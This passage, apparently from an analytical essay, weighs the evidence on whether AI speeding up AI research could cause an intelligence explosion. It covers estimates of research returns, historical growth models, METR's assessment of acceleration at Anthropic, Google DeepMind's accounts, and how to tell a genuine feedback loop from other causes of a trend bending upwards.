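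Compute would be a tighter bottleneck if, beyond some point, labour could not replace it at all. For instance, if research input were 2/(1/L + 1/K), where L is labour, K is compute and both start at 1, a billion AI researchers without more compute would only double the input. Further gains in A would then add almost nothing, ε would fall towards −β, and A would follow a power law in time even if r had looked high at the start. In their forecasts of time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assumed an extreme version of this, in which compute alone sets the pace of algorithmic progress.

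Erdil and colleagues also describe problems with measuring research input. A narrow count, such as people who work on the best chess programs, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as everyone who works on game-playing software, and so gives a lower r. Doubling a research budget may not double the research if it drives up wages. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave up on estimating r for the price of light because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all affected it. A measure of input should at least predict progress better than assuming that input has no effect, but Erdil and colleagues often found no measure that did.

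Progress can also come in jumps. From 2013 to 2024, the computing that the chess engine Stockfish needed to play at a given level fell steadily, except for a large drop in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Fitting r to the whole period would count that drop as a result of the effort by Stockfish's own developers, although much of the research on neural networks happened elsewhere.

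Older estimates from economics vary even more. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of λ and of the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the existing stock of ideas, which equals 1 − β. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives the ε that would follow if doubling the stock of ideas also doubled the research workforce.

| Study | λ | 1 − β | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
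| Abdih and Joutz (2006) | 0.21 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| Gong and colleagues (2004) | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.83 | −0.80 to 0.31 |
| Porter and Stern (2000), direct approach | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.84 to 1.19 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| Porter and Stern (2000), international spillovers | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 0.90 | −0.68 to 0.75 |
| Porter and Stern (2000), regional, language and trade spillovers | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.05 to 0.30 |

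The implied ranges combine the lowest values with each other and the highest with each other, so they are wider than any single estimate. Two of the five include zero. These studies measured national research, where a larger stock of ideas does not multiply researchers the way better software multiplies AI researchers. They are better evidence of how hard the exponents are to estimate than of their values for AI. Since λ and β can both be small, a modest error in either can move r across 1. With λ = 0.2, for example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers r from 2 to 0.67.

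Estimates for software are more directly relevant. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips, was plausible. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, notes that both papers draw heavily on the 2024 estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, so the three works are not independent evidence. The follow-up used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be.

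Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaced the single r with two kinds of progress. Capability gains let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and efficiency gains raise the output per unit of compute on tasks it already does. In this model, an explosion requires both to be fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimated that capability was probably improving fast enough and that efficiency gains were right at the threshold. An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

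If an estimate of r is centred on the threshold of 1, it should give a probability near one half that r exceeds 1, which is not a forecast of a medium-speed takeoff. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave a median of about one year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence with no increase in training compute, and stressed the wide error margins. If r is below 1, that step should take much longer, even if the superhuman coder arrives on the same day.

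### The precedent in world output

Researchers have fitted the feedback equation to records much longer than those for AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* a hyperbola for world population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion. Its percentage growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper.

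David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a version of the equation with random fluctuations to estimates of world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A positive ε has a plausible cause, since a larger economy supports more people and more research, which raise output further. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not take this literally, and growth since about 1970 has been slower than the fitted curve implied.

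Ben Garfinkel replied in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too poor to support a hyperbolic curve. Estimates of output thousands of years ago are largely guesses, and a series of separate exponentials also fits the record. In that account, growth was slow and roughly steady during the farming era, sped up during the Industrial Revolution, and then became steady at a higher rate. Both curves fit a long-run acceleration, but a hyperbola implies that growth should keep accelerating as output grows, while a series of exponentials implies a steady rate until the next transition, which the earlier data can't be used to date.

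It is also unclear whether AI records show a break or a smooth acceleration, and Epoch AI's study did not settle the question. The recent measurements are far more accurate than estimates of ancient output, but they cover only a few years and at most two or three transitions, which limits how much the added accuracy helps.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The most direct evidence on feedback so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff examined internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees.

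According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

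The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a one-off jump with the Mythos model and no change in the rate afterwards. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading harder to defend. But outsiders cannot check those models, and companies do not choose at random which internal models to build and score.

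METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up applies only to the current pace, because other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR also said its estimate might be too high because the models might be overfitted to the benchmarks and Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow. A company that catches up with its rivals accelerates even if the field does not, which would fit the lower figure of 1.4.

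In an informal poll, some staff estimated that AI sped up their work by as much as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because the respondents had not thought about them for long. Cotra reached a similar number in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by working backwards from the doubled pace.

Cotra notes that training compute and better algorithms both contribute to capability, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms normally contribute half of the progress, they must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore speed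 up four to nine times, the square of that range. She raises her guess to about ten because the easier ideas will be gone after months of faster progress.

This is one of the few calculations that apply the feedback model to current data, but its result depends on the assumed equal weights. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would need 5.2 times the labour instead of nine times. The step about easier ideas also counts against an automatic explosion, because with human staff growing no faster than before, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old rate.

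Code output gives a separate, looser check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under every economic model he tried, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

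Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. The speed-up so far does not determine ε, because a single step from one growth rate to another could be a rise in θ, the constant in front of the Jones law, followed by steady growth at the new rate. The equation with a constant ε assumes that AI does all the research, but METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

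### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the report attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

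On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, in an interview summarised by Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He said it had also contributed to a faster schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18. He did not claim that the process ran without people.

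The two accounts can both be true. Part of the difference may be timing, since three of the four models came out after Argon. More importantly, a steady trend is compatible with substantial help from AI. If ideas get harder to find, research input has to keep growing to hold the pace. Suppose it must double every year while the number of staff doubles every two years. AI would then have to raise each researcher's output by 41% a year to keep the index on a straight line. The shape of the trend, straight or bent, therefore cannot show whether feedback is present.

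### Why a bend does not identify a feedback loop

Several other causes can bend a trend upwards, and one is adding together companies that grow at different steady rates. Revenue pays for compute, and Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the growth rate of their total can rise even if each company's rate stays the same. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

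The causes make different predictions about what happens next:

| Cause of the bend | What should follow | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in compute | The bend disappears on a plot against compute | Compute for training and for experiments, by date |
| A new training method | Gains fade as the method uses up a large share of compute | Gains from each further increase in that kind of training |
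| New benchmarks or overfitting | The bend disappears on tests that developers have not targeted | One fixed set of private tasks, run on old and new models |
| One company catching up | The bend disappears at the frontier | The same index for all the leading companies |
| AI speeding up research | Research output rises for the same staff and compute, and rises more where AI does more of the work | Controlled comparisons of research with and without the newest AI |

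*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown based on the second explanation. METR is confident about training compute, but training compute is only part of the first row, because a company can also spend more on experiments.

The last row needs an experiment inside a company. Researchers could randomly assign similar projects to teams that use the newest models and teams limited to models a year old, give both the same compute, and compare how much each improves training efficiency. Varying the compute as well would show how far labour can replace it, which researchers estimating r mostly have to assume. Major improvements are rare, so the company would need many projects, and it would have to withhold its best tools from some staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much research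 AI is automating.

Once AI does nearly all the research, the exponent could be measured more directly. The growth rate equals A^ε, so plotting it against A on log-log axes gives a straight line with slope ε. With ε = 0.15, the growth rate rises by only 11% with each doubling of A. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic extends about 37% either side of its middle, and a measurement that imprecise could detect the change only after about three doublings, or about five after allowing for the spread between METR's methods. If the first doubling took six months, detecting the change would take between 16 and 25 months, and AI software would by then be eight to 32 times as good as at the start.
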